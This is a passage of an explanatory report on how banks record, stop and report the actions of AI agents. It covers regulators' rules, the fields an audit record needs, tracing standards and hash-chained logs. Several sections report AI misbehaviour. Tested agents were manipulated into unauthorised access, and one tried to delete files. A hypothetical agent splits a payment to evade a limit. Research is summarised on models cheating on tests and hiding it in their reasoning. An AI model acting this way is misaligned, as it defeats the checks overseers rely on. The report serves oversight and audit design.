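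A firm must have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. This provides a short delegation chain (the line of authority from a person to the agent that acted), but not the reasons for the order.

Another provision comes closer to automatic suspension. It requires the firm to count how often a trading strategy has executed automatically. After a preset number of repetitions, the firm's system must disable itself until a designated staff member switches it back on. The US Market Access Rule has no equivalent.

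The trader in charge and an independent risk control function must both monitor the algorithm in real time while it is trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. A bank could not meet this standard with anomaly scores that it calculates for its agents overnight.

Cancelling open orders does not undo completed trades or stop the agent from sending messages or changing records. A bank that reuses its trading kill switch for a more general agent would also need a way to revoke the agent's other permissions. None of these rules covers ordinary payments, so the invoice agent could keep repeating the same mistake without triggering a mandatory cut-off.

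### The Bank of England considers market-wide switches

The UK has no binding rules specifically for banks' AI agents. Whatever technology they use, banks have to keep orderly records of their business and promptly tell their regulators about serious failures. The UK also kept the EU's algorithmic trading standard after Brexit.

In a mid-2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, questioned whether such technology-neutral rules will remain sufficient. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports her view that firms are unlikely to be able to keep a person involved in every action an agent takes. She suggested they may need more sophisticated governance and accountability instead.

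Breeden was particularly concerned about trading agents that react to the same event in the same way. Each agent might stay within its bank's limits while together they drive prices down. A bank's kill switch does little against this, because the bank sees only its own agents. The Bank of England is therefore working with the Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

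The institutions are also considering whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market. Breeden said firms currently use autonomous AI in trading mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She also raised the possibility of systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, describes good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawing on its supervisory work and testing programmes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the publication contains 20 short case studies and covers agentic AI, but the FCA calls the examples illustrative and non-exhaustive. They show banks what the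 regulator considers sensible but add no duty to log tool calls or install a kill switch.

### Singapore allows one hour to report

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents as well as older models. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. Those ratings would determine how strict the bank's controls need to be, including human oversight, monitoring and the ability to audit the system.

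MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final guidelines, but it is unclear whether it has issued them. Even final guidelines would not carry penalties for non-compliance, although MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's overall risk.

MAS's notice on technology risk management, by contrast, is binding. A bank must notify MAS within one hour of discovering a relevant incident and normally has 14 days to submit an analysis of its cause and impact. A relevant incident is a failure of a critical system or a security breach that has a severe and widespread effect on the bank's operations or materially affects its service to customers.

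The invoice agent would clearly not meet that test. The fraud-hold agent probably would if customers could not use their cards. The bank would then have one hour from discovery, less time than in the EU or the United States.

The notice also limits unscheduled downtime to four hours in any 12 months for each critical system that affects operations or customers. If an agent is part of such a system, one five-hour suspension could break the limit, even if it was the right decision. Banks in Singapore therefore have a strong reason to build a fallback process that works without the agent.

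### India's draft names kill switches

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued its draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) on 24 June 2026 and invited comments until 24 July (RBI, 2026). The draft applies to commercial banks and to many other lenders and financial firms. It is unclear whether the RBI has issued a final version.

Its definition of a model is much wider than that in the new US guidance and includes AI and even rule-based tools if they materially affect decisions. A spreadsheet that calculates loan prices becomes a model once the bank uses the result to set its rates. At an Indian bank, the invoice agent and its anomaly detector could therefore both need independent validation before and after deployment, and a rule that blocks large payments might too.

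Under the draft, banks should have "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements" for their AI models. People should periodically review the models' decisions for anomalies, and banks should account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Continuity plans should include fallback mechanisms such as manual work. The draft does not specify how quickly the mechanisms must stop a model, what should trigger them or how often banks should test them.

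The provisions on records are less suited to agents. A bank would log a model's changes, versions and approvals, and keep a retired model in its inventory for at least ten years. Those records would show which version of the invoice agent was running on a given morning, but not which documents it read. AI models would need extra documentation to make them traceable, reproducible and auditable. This requirement arguably covers session records, but the draft does not mention them.

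The RBI wants a committee of the bank's board to review reports of breaches, and the bank to learn from incidents and near misses. The draft does not require banks to report a suspension to the RBI. Since 2022, separate rules from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, have required companies to report listed cyber incidents within six hours. The list expressly includes malicious or suspicious activity affecting AI systems, so it may cover an agent that an attacker has manipulated. CERT-In also requires companies to keep the logs of all their systems for 180 days.

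### Should there be a fixed minimum?

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a consultation draft on 10 June, offered financial firms a "menu" of 12 practices, from board oversight to managing suppliers, which they could adapt to their size and the risk of each use. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the practices raise the question of whether a firm can show what it allowed an agent to do, which data and tools the agent accessed, where the agent needed a person's approval and what it then did.

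The final version followed on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices remain voluntary. It also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without authorisation, and one agent tried to delete data files. These tests show that manipulation is possible, but not how often it succeeds against agents in daily use.

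The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents between the two versions. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. For the invoice agent, a change to a supplier's account number would be an obvious trigger. A clerk could then have called the supplier and stopped the €9,400 payment.

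The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB now warns that agents do not reason like humans and that new tools or prompts can change their capabilities. The login and human supervisor that BNY gives each digital employee still help with identification and accountability, but a bank cannot assume that an agent will understand an instruction, or the limits of its job, as an employee would.

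Respondents to the consultation disagreed about whether every bank should have to meet a fixed minimum of controls. In its *Response to Consultation*, JPMorgan Chase opposes a uniform set and argues that each firm should choose controls based on its own risk assessment, because agents differ in what they can do, which systems they reach and how much harm they can cause. The bank adds that fixed technical requirements could soon be out of date, since many controls are still new and some depend on information from outside suppliers.

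Certavixx Technologies, which proposes its own method for assuring AI systems, argues in its *Response to Consultation* that a menu "needs a floor". Otherwise a bank could use strength in one area to offset weakness in another. Good board oversight, for instance, cannot make up for a missing record of what an agent did. The company proposes four red lines that no other control could offset: unrestricted access to customers' funds, unbounded use of tools, no immutable audit trail and an untested emergency stop.

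For the last of these, Stephen T, an individual respondent, wants a set time between the decision to stop an agent and its full deactivation, as well as regular drills. Deactivation should also revoke the credentials of any agents to which the first has delegated work, because an agent whose credentials still work has not really been stopped.

The two sides agree more on substance than on form. JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms keep enough records to reconstruct who authorised an agent's material actions and under what authority. It is more cautious about stopping agents, saying that firms "should consider" being able to halt or suspend them in proportion to the risk. Certavixx's proposal would require a bank to test the invoice agent's stop control, but under JPMorgan Chase's wording, a bank that rated the agent as low-risk because it can spend only €50,000 a day might never do so.

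A uniform minimum would be a burden, particularly for a bank like DBS with its thousands of personal agents. Certavixx would reduce that burden by linking controls to an agent's authority to act, so an assistant that only summarises documents would need fewer controls than one that pays suppliers. With controls scaled this way, the case for a minimum is fairly strong for agents that can move money, because a bank cannot reconstruct a session it never recorded and may discover during an incident that an untested stop mechanism does not work. The FSB's final practices are still a flexible framework, so for now each bank's supervisor has to decide whether to insist on these controls.

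### The rules by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and text | Record | Stop | Report | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems only | Automatic event logs, generally for at least six months | A person can halt the system; the deployer must suspend dangerous use | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Binding | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| EU: DORA | Access, changes, operations and network traffic | Containment plans and severable network connections | Major incidents, within 4 hours of classification and normally 24 hours of awareness | Binding | Since 17 January 2025 |
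| EU: Delegated Regulation 2017/589, trading only | The algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order | Cancellation of all open orders; automatic cut-off after repeated executions | Internal alerts within 5 seconds | Binding | Since January 2018 |
| UK: general rules and FCA examples | Orderly business records | No rule specific to agents; market-wide switches under study | Serious failures, promptly | Rules binding, examples illustrative | FCA examples from October 2026 |
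| Singapore: AI guidelines | AI inventory and auditability | Human oversight in proportion to risk | No separate AI deadline | Proposed, non-binding | Proposed November 2025; final status unclear |
| Singapore: technology risk notice | Analysis of an incident's cause and impact | At most 4 hours of unscheduled downtime in 12 months for critical systems | Within 1 hour of discovery | Binding | In force |
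| India: RBI draft | Model changes, versions and approvals | Override, suspension and deactivation, including kill switches | Breaches to a board committee | Draft guidance | Issued 24 June 2026; final status unclear |
| India: CERT-In rules | System logs for 180 days | No stop rule for agents | Listed cyber incidents within 6 hours | Binding | Since 2022 |
| International: FSB practices | Documentation in proportion to risk | Human oversight, with triggers for approval | No deadline | Voluntary | Final version 15 October 2026 |

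## What should the record of an agent's action contain?

Current rules let banks decide most of what an audit record contains. A bank can start with the questions an investigator will ask about an action: who acted, for whom, under what authority, on what information, with what effect, and who approved it. The record should include any field needed to answer one of these questions.

JPMorgan Chase gives a similar list in its response to the FSB. It wants to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and traditional software, and to know who or what invoked, approved, configured or supervised the agent. It also wants to trace the basis for each action, including what the agent retrieved, which tools it called, what triggered it and which authorisation decisions applied. For material actions, it recommends authorisation records, which it calls "delegated-lineage records", that would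 also show how authority changed as it passed from one agent to the next. JPMorgan Chase presents all this as part of a framework it is still building for more advanced agents, so the response is good evidence of what a large bank expects to need but gives little information about what its logs contain today.

### The record of a €9,000 payment

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier €9,000. The table shows what the bank might store for the tool call that creates the payment. All entries are illustrative.

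| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | To put the event in order with events in other systems |
| Agent | invoice-agent-02, version 4.1 | To separate its actions from those of staff and other agents |
| Session and trace identifiers | S-5518; 7f3a… | To find everything else that happened on this task |
| Delegation chain | Clerk 3307, then invoice-agent-02 | To know for whom the agent acted |
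| Instruction | "Pay this morning's invoices" | To compare the action with the request |
| Authority | Payment mandate, version 3: existing suppliers, up to €10,000 each | To establish whether the agent had permission at the time |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact model release; standing instructions, version 12 | To find other sessions that may share a fault |
| Data retrieved | Copy of invoice 2291, account ending 4471; supplier record, account ending 4471 | To know what information the agent had |
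| Tool and arguments | Create payment: €9,000, supplier 884, account ending 4471 | To know exactly what the agent requested |
| Rule results | Single-payment limit: passed; daily limit: passed, €27,500 of €50,000 used | To see which checks ran and on what figures |
| Anomaly score | 0.21 from detector version 6; alert threshold 0.80 | To see whether the bank had a warning |
| Human approval | None needed under mandate version 3 | To tell a payment that needed no approval from one that lacked it |
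| Outcome | Accepted, payment reference P-20817 | To connect the request with the money that moved |

The record should include the mandate's version number because permissions change. If the bank cuts an agent's payment limit to €5,000 in January, an investigator who checks a larger payment from December against the current mandate will wrongly conclude that the agent exceeded its limit.

The record should also name the model precisely. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that the model that responds can have a different name from the one the program requested. A request for "gpt-4o", for example, may go to a dated release. A bank that stores only the general name may not notice that the supplier changed the release between two sessions. The standing instructions, which the bank writes once and sends to the model in every session,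 can also change the agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

When a person approves an action, the record should show the person's name, the time, what the agent proposed, what information the person saw and what the person changed. JPMorgan Chase suggests reviewing patterns of approval, modification and override to detect rubber-stamping, which a bank can do only if it has kept these details.

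For an action that changes data, the outcome field should contain both the old value and the new one. Otherwise the bank may know that the agent changed a supplier's account number but be unable to restore the original. If a result arrives late, for instance when the receiving bank returns a payment that the payment system had accepted, the bank should add it as a new entry linked to the first.

### Refused and failed actions

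A record that contains only completed actions can make a troubling session look ordinary. Suppose an agent tries to pay a €12,000 invoice in full, and the bank's rule check refuses the payment because it exceeds the single-payment limit. The agent then creates two payments of €6,000, each within the limit. The completed actions look like two routine payments to one supplier. Only the refused request shows that the agent split the payment to get around the limit.

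The record should include failures and retries. If the payment system is slow to respond, the agent may assume that its request failed and send it again, with the result that the system processes both requests. An investigator can use the record of the timeout and the retry to see that the two identical payments were for one invoice. The record also shows how many times the agent tried, which helps the bank spot an agent stuck in a loop.

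### A reconstruction that fails

Two weeks after the €9,000 payment, the supplier complains that no money has arrived, and the account ending 4471 turns out to belong to a fraudster. Suppose the bank kept every field except the data the agent retrieved, and the supplier database stores only current values. The investigator can see that the agent read the invoice, looked up the supplier and paid the account ending 4471, and that the database now contains the same number.

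Someone may have put the false number into the database before the session began, in which case the agent would have found the same number in both places and paid as intended. Or the database may still have held the genuine number, and the agent may have used the one on a forged invoice instead. A clerk could then have copied the false number into the database, believing the record was out of date.

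The bank's response depends on which of these happened. If an intruder altered the database, suspending the agent would leave the intruder's access open, and payments by human clerks would be at risk too. If the agent trusted a forged invoice over the bank's own record, other fraudsters could use the same trick until the bank stopped the agent. The missing field would have settled the question by showing that the supplier record already contained the account ending 4471 when the agent looked it up.

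### An agent that uses a person's login

The field that identifies the agent is useless if the agent logs in as someone else. According to the law firm Hunton, an outside agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, so the bank's systems cannot distinguish it from the customer.

Several large US financial firms restricted such agents in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* sets out four of the decisions:

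- JPMorgan Chase said on 13 October that it would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts.
- Citigroup said on 16 October that outside agents may not log in to a customer's account or make transactions directly on its digital platforms.
- Charles Schwab, a brokerage and bank, said the same day that it was blocking unauthorised agents' attempts to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week.
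- Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright. Under terms effective from 24 November, customers use them at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

All four still let customers share account data on a read-only basis through approved services. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, Bank of America is also limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for the payments they make, and it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. Morgan Stanley has also blocked outside agents, although Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that it had not seen rogue agents in its systems.

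There is little evidence of harm. Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions beyond their users' instructions, but Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. The Paypers cites an estimate that it would cost JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits.

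Schwab's figure covers only the attempts it recognised. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says banks may struggle to tell agents from customers. Both can be true if banks rely on clues other than the login, such as an unfamiliar device or unusually fast clicks. If an agent gave no such clues, the bank would log its actions as the customer's and would not count them as agent attempts.

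JPMorgan Chase is also changing its contract so that, from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, and the bank will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. This term may help decide who bears a loss, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the customer asked for the transfer. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let a personal agent signal that it is acting for a customer, and the bank could at least record that signal.

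The problem is easier to fix inside the bank, because the bank issues the logins. The invoice agent should have its own login, and each record should name both the agent and the person it acted for. If the agent used the clerk's login, the bank could not count the agent's payments separately or cut off the agent without also locking out the clerk.

RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, describes how to pass both names from one system to another. A token is a digital pass that a program presents when it makes a request. Under what the standard calls impersonation, the receiving system cannot tell the program from the person it represents. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token can name the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token can also list earlier actors, which gives the receiving system a delegation chain to store.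 Those earlier actors are listed for information only, and a system must not use them to decide whether to grant access.

JPMorgan Chase distinguishes agents that have their own identities, agents that represent individuals and agents that act as privileged parts of a system, and notes that each type raises different questions of authorisation and accountability. The invoice agent represents the clerk when the clerk gives it a task. If it instead ran every night on a schedule, it would not be acting for a particular person, so its delegation chain would have to start with the person who approved the schedule.

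### Joining the records from several systems

The €9,000 payment leaves records in the agent's own program, the supplier database, the rule check and the payment system. If the agent uses a sub-agent to extract the invoice details, the sub-agent leaves records too. An investigator could try to match these records by time and amount, but that becomes guesswork when the agent runs dozens of sessions at once.

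A trace identifier solves this. The agent's program generates a random identifier at the start of the session and sends it with every request, and each system stores it with its own record. The W3C, which sets standards for the web, has defined the headers that carry this information between services. According to http.dev, the main header contains a version number, the trace identifier, a parent identifier and a set of flags. The trace identifier stays the same, while the parent identifier changes at each step to show which operation led to the next.

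In the invoice session, the agent's program might record "create payment" as step 5 and send that number to the payment system with the trace identifier. The payment system records its own work as step 6, with step 5 as the parent. The sub-agent's model calls and tool calls have the sub-agent's step as their parent. An investigator can search for the trace identifier to collect all these records and arrange them as a tree. The tree could show, for example, that a wrong account number first appeared in the sub-agent's output.

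The chain breaks wherever a system fails to pass the identifier on. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Greptime describes a typical fault in which the agent produces one trace and the tool's server produces another, with nothing to connect them. MCP's documentation now explains how to put the trace identifiers inside each message, and some of its software kits already do so. The official Python kit also creates a record of each tool call, including the request number and the name of the tool, but these details would not show the amount of a payment or the account it went to.

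If an older payment system has nowhere to store a trace identifier, the bank has to use the payment reference in the outcome field to match the agent's records to the payment system's. The session identifier is still useful, because a session that waits overnight for a person's approval may resume under a new trace.

Engineers built tracing to find slow or broken services, and they often keep only a sample of traces to save space. A flag in the header controls this sampling. For an audit trail, the bank has to switch sampling off or store its audit records separately, because it cannot know in advance which session it will need to investigate. A shared identifier shows that records belong together, but it does not prove that the agent had authority to act.

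### What OpenTelemetry covers and omits

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for data about how software is running. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to many of the fields in the payment record, so that tools from different suppliers can read them. The project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), published by the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the conventions were still marked as in development and had no official release by 21 August.

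The table compares the bank's fields with two OpenTelemetry documents. *Gen AI* lists fields, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives rules for recording an agent's work.

| Field in the bank's record | OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions |
|---|---|
| Agent, version and session | Covered; the session is a "conversation" |
| Model requested and model that responded | Covered |
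| Prompt version | A name for the prompt, but no separate version |
| Tool name | Covered |
| Tool arguments and results | Covered, but optional |
| Instructions, inputs and outputs | Covered, but optional |
| Documents retrieved | An identifier and a relevance score for each document |
| Anomaly score | No dedicated field, though a general evaluation score could hold it |
| Person who delegated the task | No field |
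| Authority, rule results and human approval | No field |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises software not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. A bank that kept the default settings could therefore record that the invoice agent called "create payment" but not the €9,000 amount or the account number, leaving an investigator with less information than its ordinary payment log would provide.

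A bank that opts in can attach the content to the trace, or store it separately and keep only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data, since the bank can then restrict who reads an invoice without hiding the whole trace from its engineers. It also advises that software that can upload content to separate storage should do so even for sessions that sampling would drop, which would let a bank keep the full content of every session while sampling the rest of its monitoring data.

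The bank has to add the missing fields itself, to record whom the agent acted for, under what authority and with whose approval. They are missing largely because OpenTelemetry is designed to help engineers fix problems such as a slow service, which they can usually do without knowing who authorised the request. The field names may also change. Greptime notes that version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field for the model's supplier and replaced the format for storing conversations. A bank that must search several years of records should therefore store the version of the conventions with each record.

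### Why a rerun cannot replace the record

An investigator cannot count on recovering a lost session by running the agent again. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and Wang notes that the same request can produce different outputs. Some suppliers let the user set a "seed" to control the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

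Switching off the random choices may not be enough either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) sent one model the same question 1,000 times with those choices switched off and received 80 different answers. The server processes requests from different users in groups, and the size of a group affects the order of the calculations, which changes tiny rounding errors. Occasionally such an error changes a word, and everything after that word may then change too. He received 1,000 identical answers after rewriting parts of the software, so a bank that runs its own model can get exact repetition, although the model runs somewhat more slowly. A bank that buys access to a supplier's model usually can't change the software in this way.

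The agent's surroundings also change. In the €9,400 case, the agent replaced the account number in the supplier record. If the bank reran the agent the next day, it would find the same number on the invoice and in the database, so the original conflict would be gone. A rerun with access to live systems could also send the money twice.

The bank therefore has to store what the model received and returned at each step, including the results of every tool call. An investigator can then follow the original session without rerunning it. The bank can also give the model the same stored inputs 100 times in a test environment and count how often it accepts the new account number. If it does so 60 times, for example, the bank has a general weakness to fix. If it does so once, the original session may have been a rare event, though one that could recur among thousands of invoices.

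### Should the bank keep the model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they choose an action. For the €9,400 payment, the model might write that the invoice is newer than the supplier record and so probably contains the correct account number. An investigator would learn within seconds what could otherwise take hours to infer. But the written reasoning is also model output, and it may omit or misstate what led to the action.

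Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that reading a model's reasoning helps considerably in detecting misbehavior. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught about 95% of certain kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, but about 60% when it saw only the actions. However, when the researchers trained the first model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. A bank that trains its agents should therefore avoid rewarding them for reasoning that looks harmless.

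Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. If a forged invoice influenced the invoice agent in a similar way, the agent's reasoning might not mention it.

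Task difficulty may partly explain why these findings differ. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argue that written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot complete the task without it. Copying an account number from an invoice takes almost no reasoning, so the written reasoning may be least reliable for the kind of mistake that worries the bank. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and none involved a bank's agent, so their percentages should not be applied directly to a current payment agent.

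The bank may not have the full text of the model's reasoning. Some suppliers return only a summary, and Wang points out that OpenTelemetry's records do not expose a model's private reasoning. One standard field counts the units of text the model used for reasoning, which shows how long the reasoning was but not what the model considered.

On balance, a bank should keep the reasoning it receives for agents that can move money, and label it as the model's own explanation. Investigators can use it as a source of leads. For example, if the reasoning includes a claim that the account number matches the supplier record, an investigator can check the claim against the stored lookup result, and a mismatch would be an important finding. But the reasoning cannot replace any other field. An agent's statement that the clerk approved a payment is not evidence of approval unless the approval system also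 recorded it.

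## How are the records protected, and how long are they kept?

Records that an agent's own program writes and stores are weak evidence of what the agent did. The gateway that carries the agent's tool calls to the bank's other systems should write the audit records, and the bank should store them where neither the agent nor the staff who run it can change them. A hash chain can then show whether someone has altered an entry. To find missing entries, the bank has to compare the records with its payment ledger.

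### Who writes the record

Agent software usually keeps its own records. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the program running the agent wrote the records. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting that program, and the other three kept only a log that the program itself added to.

Such records can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model's reply contained several, the program rejected it and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The program rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or for one other. If the invoice agent's program worked the same way, the model could request three payments at once, have that reply rejected, and then make one payment, and the record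 would contain only the last request.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that logs every decision to allow or refuse an agent's call. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It can log only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in file and web tools, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The invoice agent should therefore be able to reach the supplier database and the payment system only through the gateway.

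The gateway also doesn't record what passes between the agent's program and the language model, so the bank needs a second recorder there to capture instructions and replies. The approval system should record approvals itself.

Staff may have reasons to change a record too, for example an engineer whose faulty prompt led to the €9,400 payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two controls in the US government's NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. AU-9 protects audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion, and AC-5 separates duties. The people who can edit the invoice agent's prompts should therefore not administer its log.

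### How a hash chain exposes a change

Reading a record carefully is a poor way to find out whether someone has altered it. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and showed the altered and original versions to human readers. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A hash chain makes the check mechanical. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text that produces the same string. For each entry, the gateway joins the previous entry's hash to the new content and hashes the result:

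hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

The table shows four entries from the €9,400 session, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. Someone later edits entry 2 to make it look as if the supplier record had always held the invoice's account number, which would hide the agent's mistake.

| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
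|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice: account ending 3058 | 3a91 | 3a91 |
| 2 | Look up supplier: account ending 7716 (edited to 3058) | c07e | 91bd |
| 3 | Update supplier: account ending 3058 | 5d22 | 0f6a |
| 4 | Create payment: €9,400 to account ending 3058 | e8b4 | 7c35 |

A checking program recalculates the hashes in order and finds the mismatch at entry 2. If the editor also replaces the stored hash of entry 2 with 91bd, the check fails at entry 3, because the gateway calculated entry 3's hash, 5d22, from the old value, c07e. To hide the edit, the editor has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end.

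### Deleted endings and rebuilt chains

Someone with full control of the log can rebuild the chain so that it passes every check. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the earlier entries still form a valid chain without it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone revealed them at every position except the final entry, which in a bank may record the payment that has just gone wrong.

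The remedy is to anchor the chain by regularly sending the latest hash and the number of entries to someone whom the team running the log does not control. If internal audit holds the note "4 entries, e8b4", a log with three entries or one whose last hash is 7c35 will not match it. The note contains no customer data.

An anchor protects only the entries that precede it. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, an agent that produces one event per second and anchors every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes of recent entries unprotected. Anchoring every ten events cuts that to ten seconds. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, suggests that high-risk systems might anchor after every privileged action. For the invoice agent, those actions would be payments and changes to supplier records.

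The bank can also use an outside timestamping service. *Mandato* (2026) notes that qualified timestamps carry a legal presumption of integrity under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services. Another option is a public blockchain, which Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. They consider it justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. A bank that has an external auditor or a timestamping service rarely needs a blockchain.

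Kodathala's gateway gives every entry a sequence number, which helps its checking program locate a fault and tell a missing entry from an altered one. A payment that bypasses the gateway gets no number, so the numbering can't reveal it.

### Payments missing from the log

A hash chain does not show whether the recorder left out or invented events. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one agent program's own record, then made the program omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

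To find such faults, the bank has to reconcile the audit trail with a record that someone else writes. Suppose the payment ledger shows 41 payments from the invoice agent's login on one day and the audit trail shows 40. The agent may have reached the payment system by another route, the audit trail may have lost an entry, or someone else may have used the login. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which the mail gateway recorded four emails and the agent's log recorded three. The fourth email remains unexplained until another record shows who sent it.

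The comparison has to run in both directions, because the audit trail may also contain a payment that the ledger lacks. Each ledger payment should match only one log entry. In the *Hearsay* tests, an attacker model got past the comparison 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. After the researchers let each genuine item count only once, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

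In those tests, reconciliation with rules fixed in advance found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On an earlier set of runs, however, the rules the researchers had named beforehand wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless feature of the record formats. All the tests used programming tasks. Payments should be easier to match because each has an amount, an account and a reference, but a bank would still need to test its rules on its own records.

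Zhao also shows why a claim such as "a person approved every supplier change" is easier to disprove than to prove. A single change without an approval disproves it, provided the approval log is complete. To prove it, the bank needs an independent list of all the changes, such as the supplier database's own change log.

### False data recorded faithfully

If a fraudster sends a forged invoice and the agent pays it, the gateway will correctly record the false account number. The hash chain will be valid, and the payment ledger will match the audit trail because the money went to that account.

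Only information from outside the session can expose the forgery. Dai and colleagues built a similar case in which an altered program changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached the model or the record, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false results. A separate log of whether each test process had succeeded revealed the failures in all 11 runs that had any to hide. For an invoice, the bank could call the supplier on a number it already has, or ask the receiving bank whether the account belongs to that supplier.

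### Write-once storage and Merkle trees

Write-once storage blocks any change or deletion until a set date, so it prevents tampering, whereas a hash chain only reveals it. It is one of the two methods that SEC Rule 17a-4 allows broker-dealers to use. Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that its security depends on the device working correctly. Mistakes, such as a password that the gateway logged by accident, also can't be removed before that date.

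A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that someone can verify one record without seeing the others. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. A program hashes each record, combines the four hashes in pairs, and combines the two results into a single top hash. To check record 1 against the top hash, an auditor needs only that record, the hash of record 2 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. For 100,000 records, the auditor would need about 17 hashes. A bank could use this to prove to a supplier's lawyers that a payment is in its records without showing them any other supplier's payments.

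Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. This setup, together with anchoring and reconciliation, is a sensible choice for the invoice agent. The bank can add a Merkle tree if outsiders often need to verify individual records.

### Should the agent stop when logging fails?

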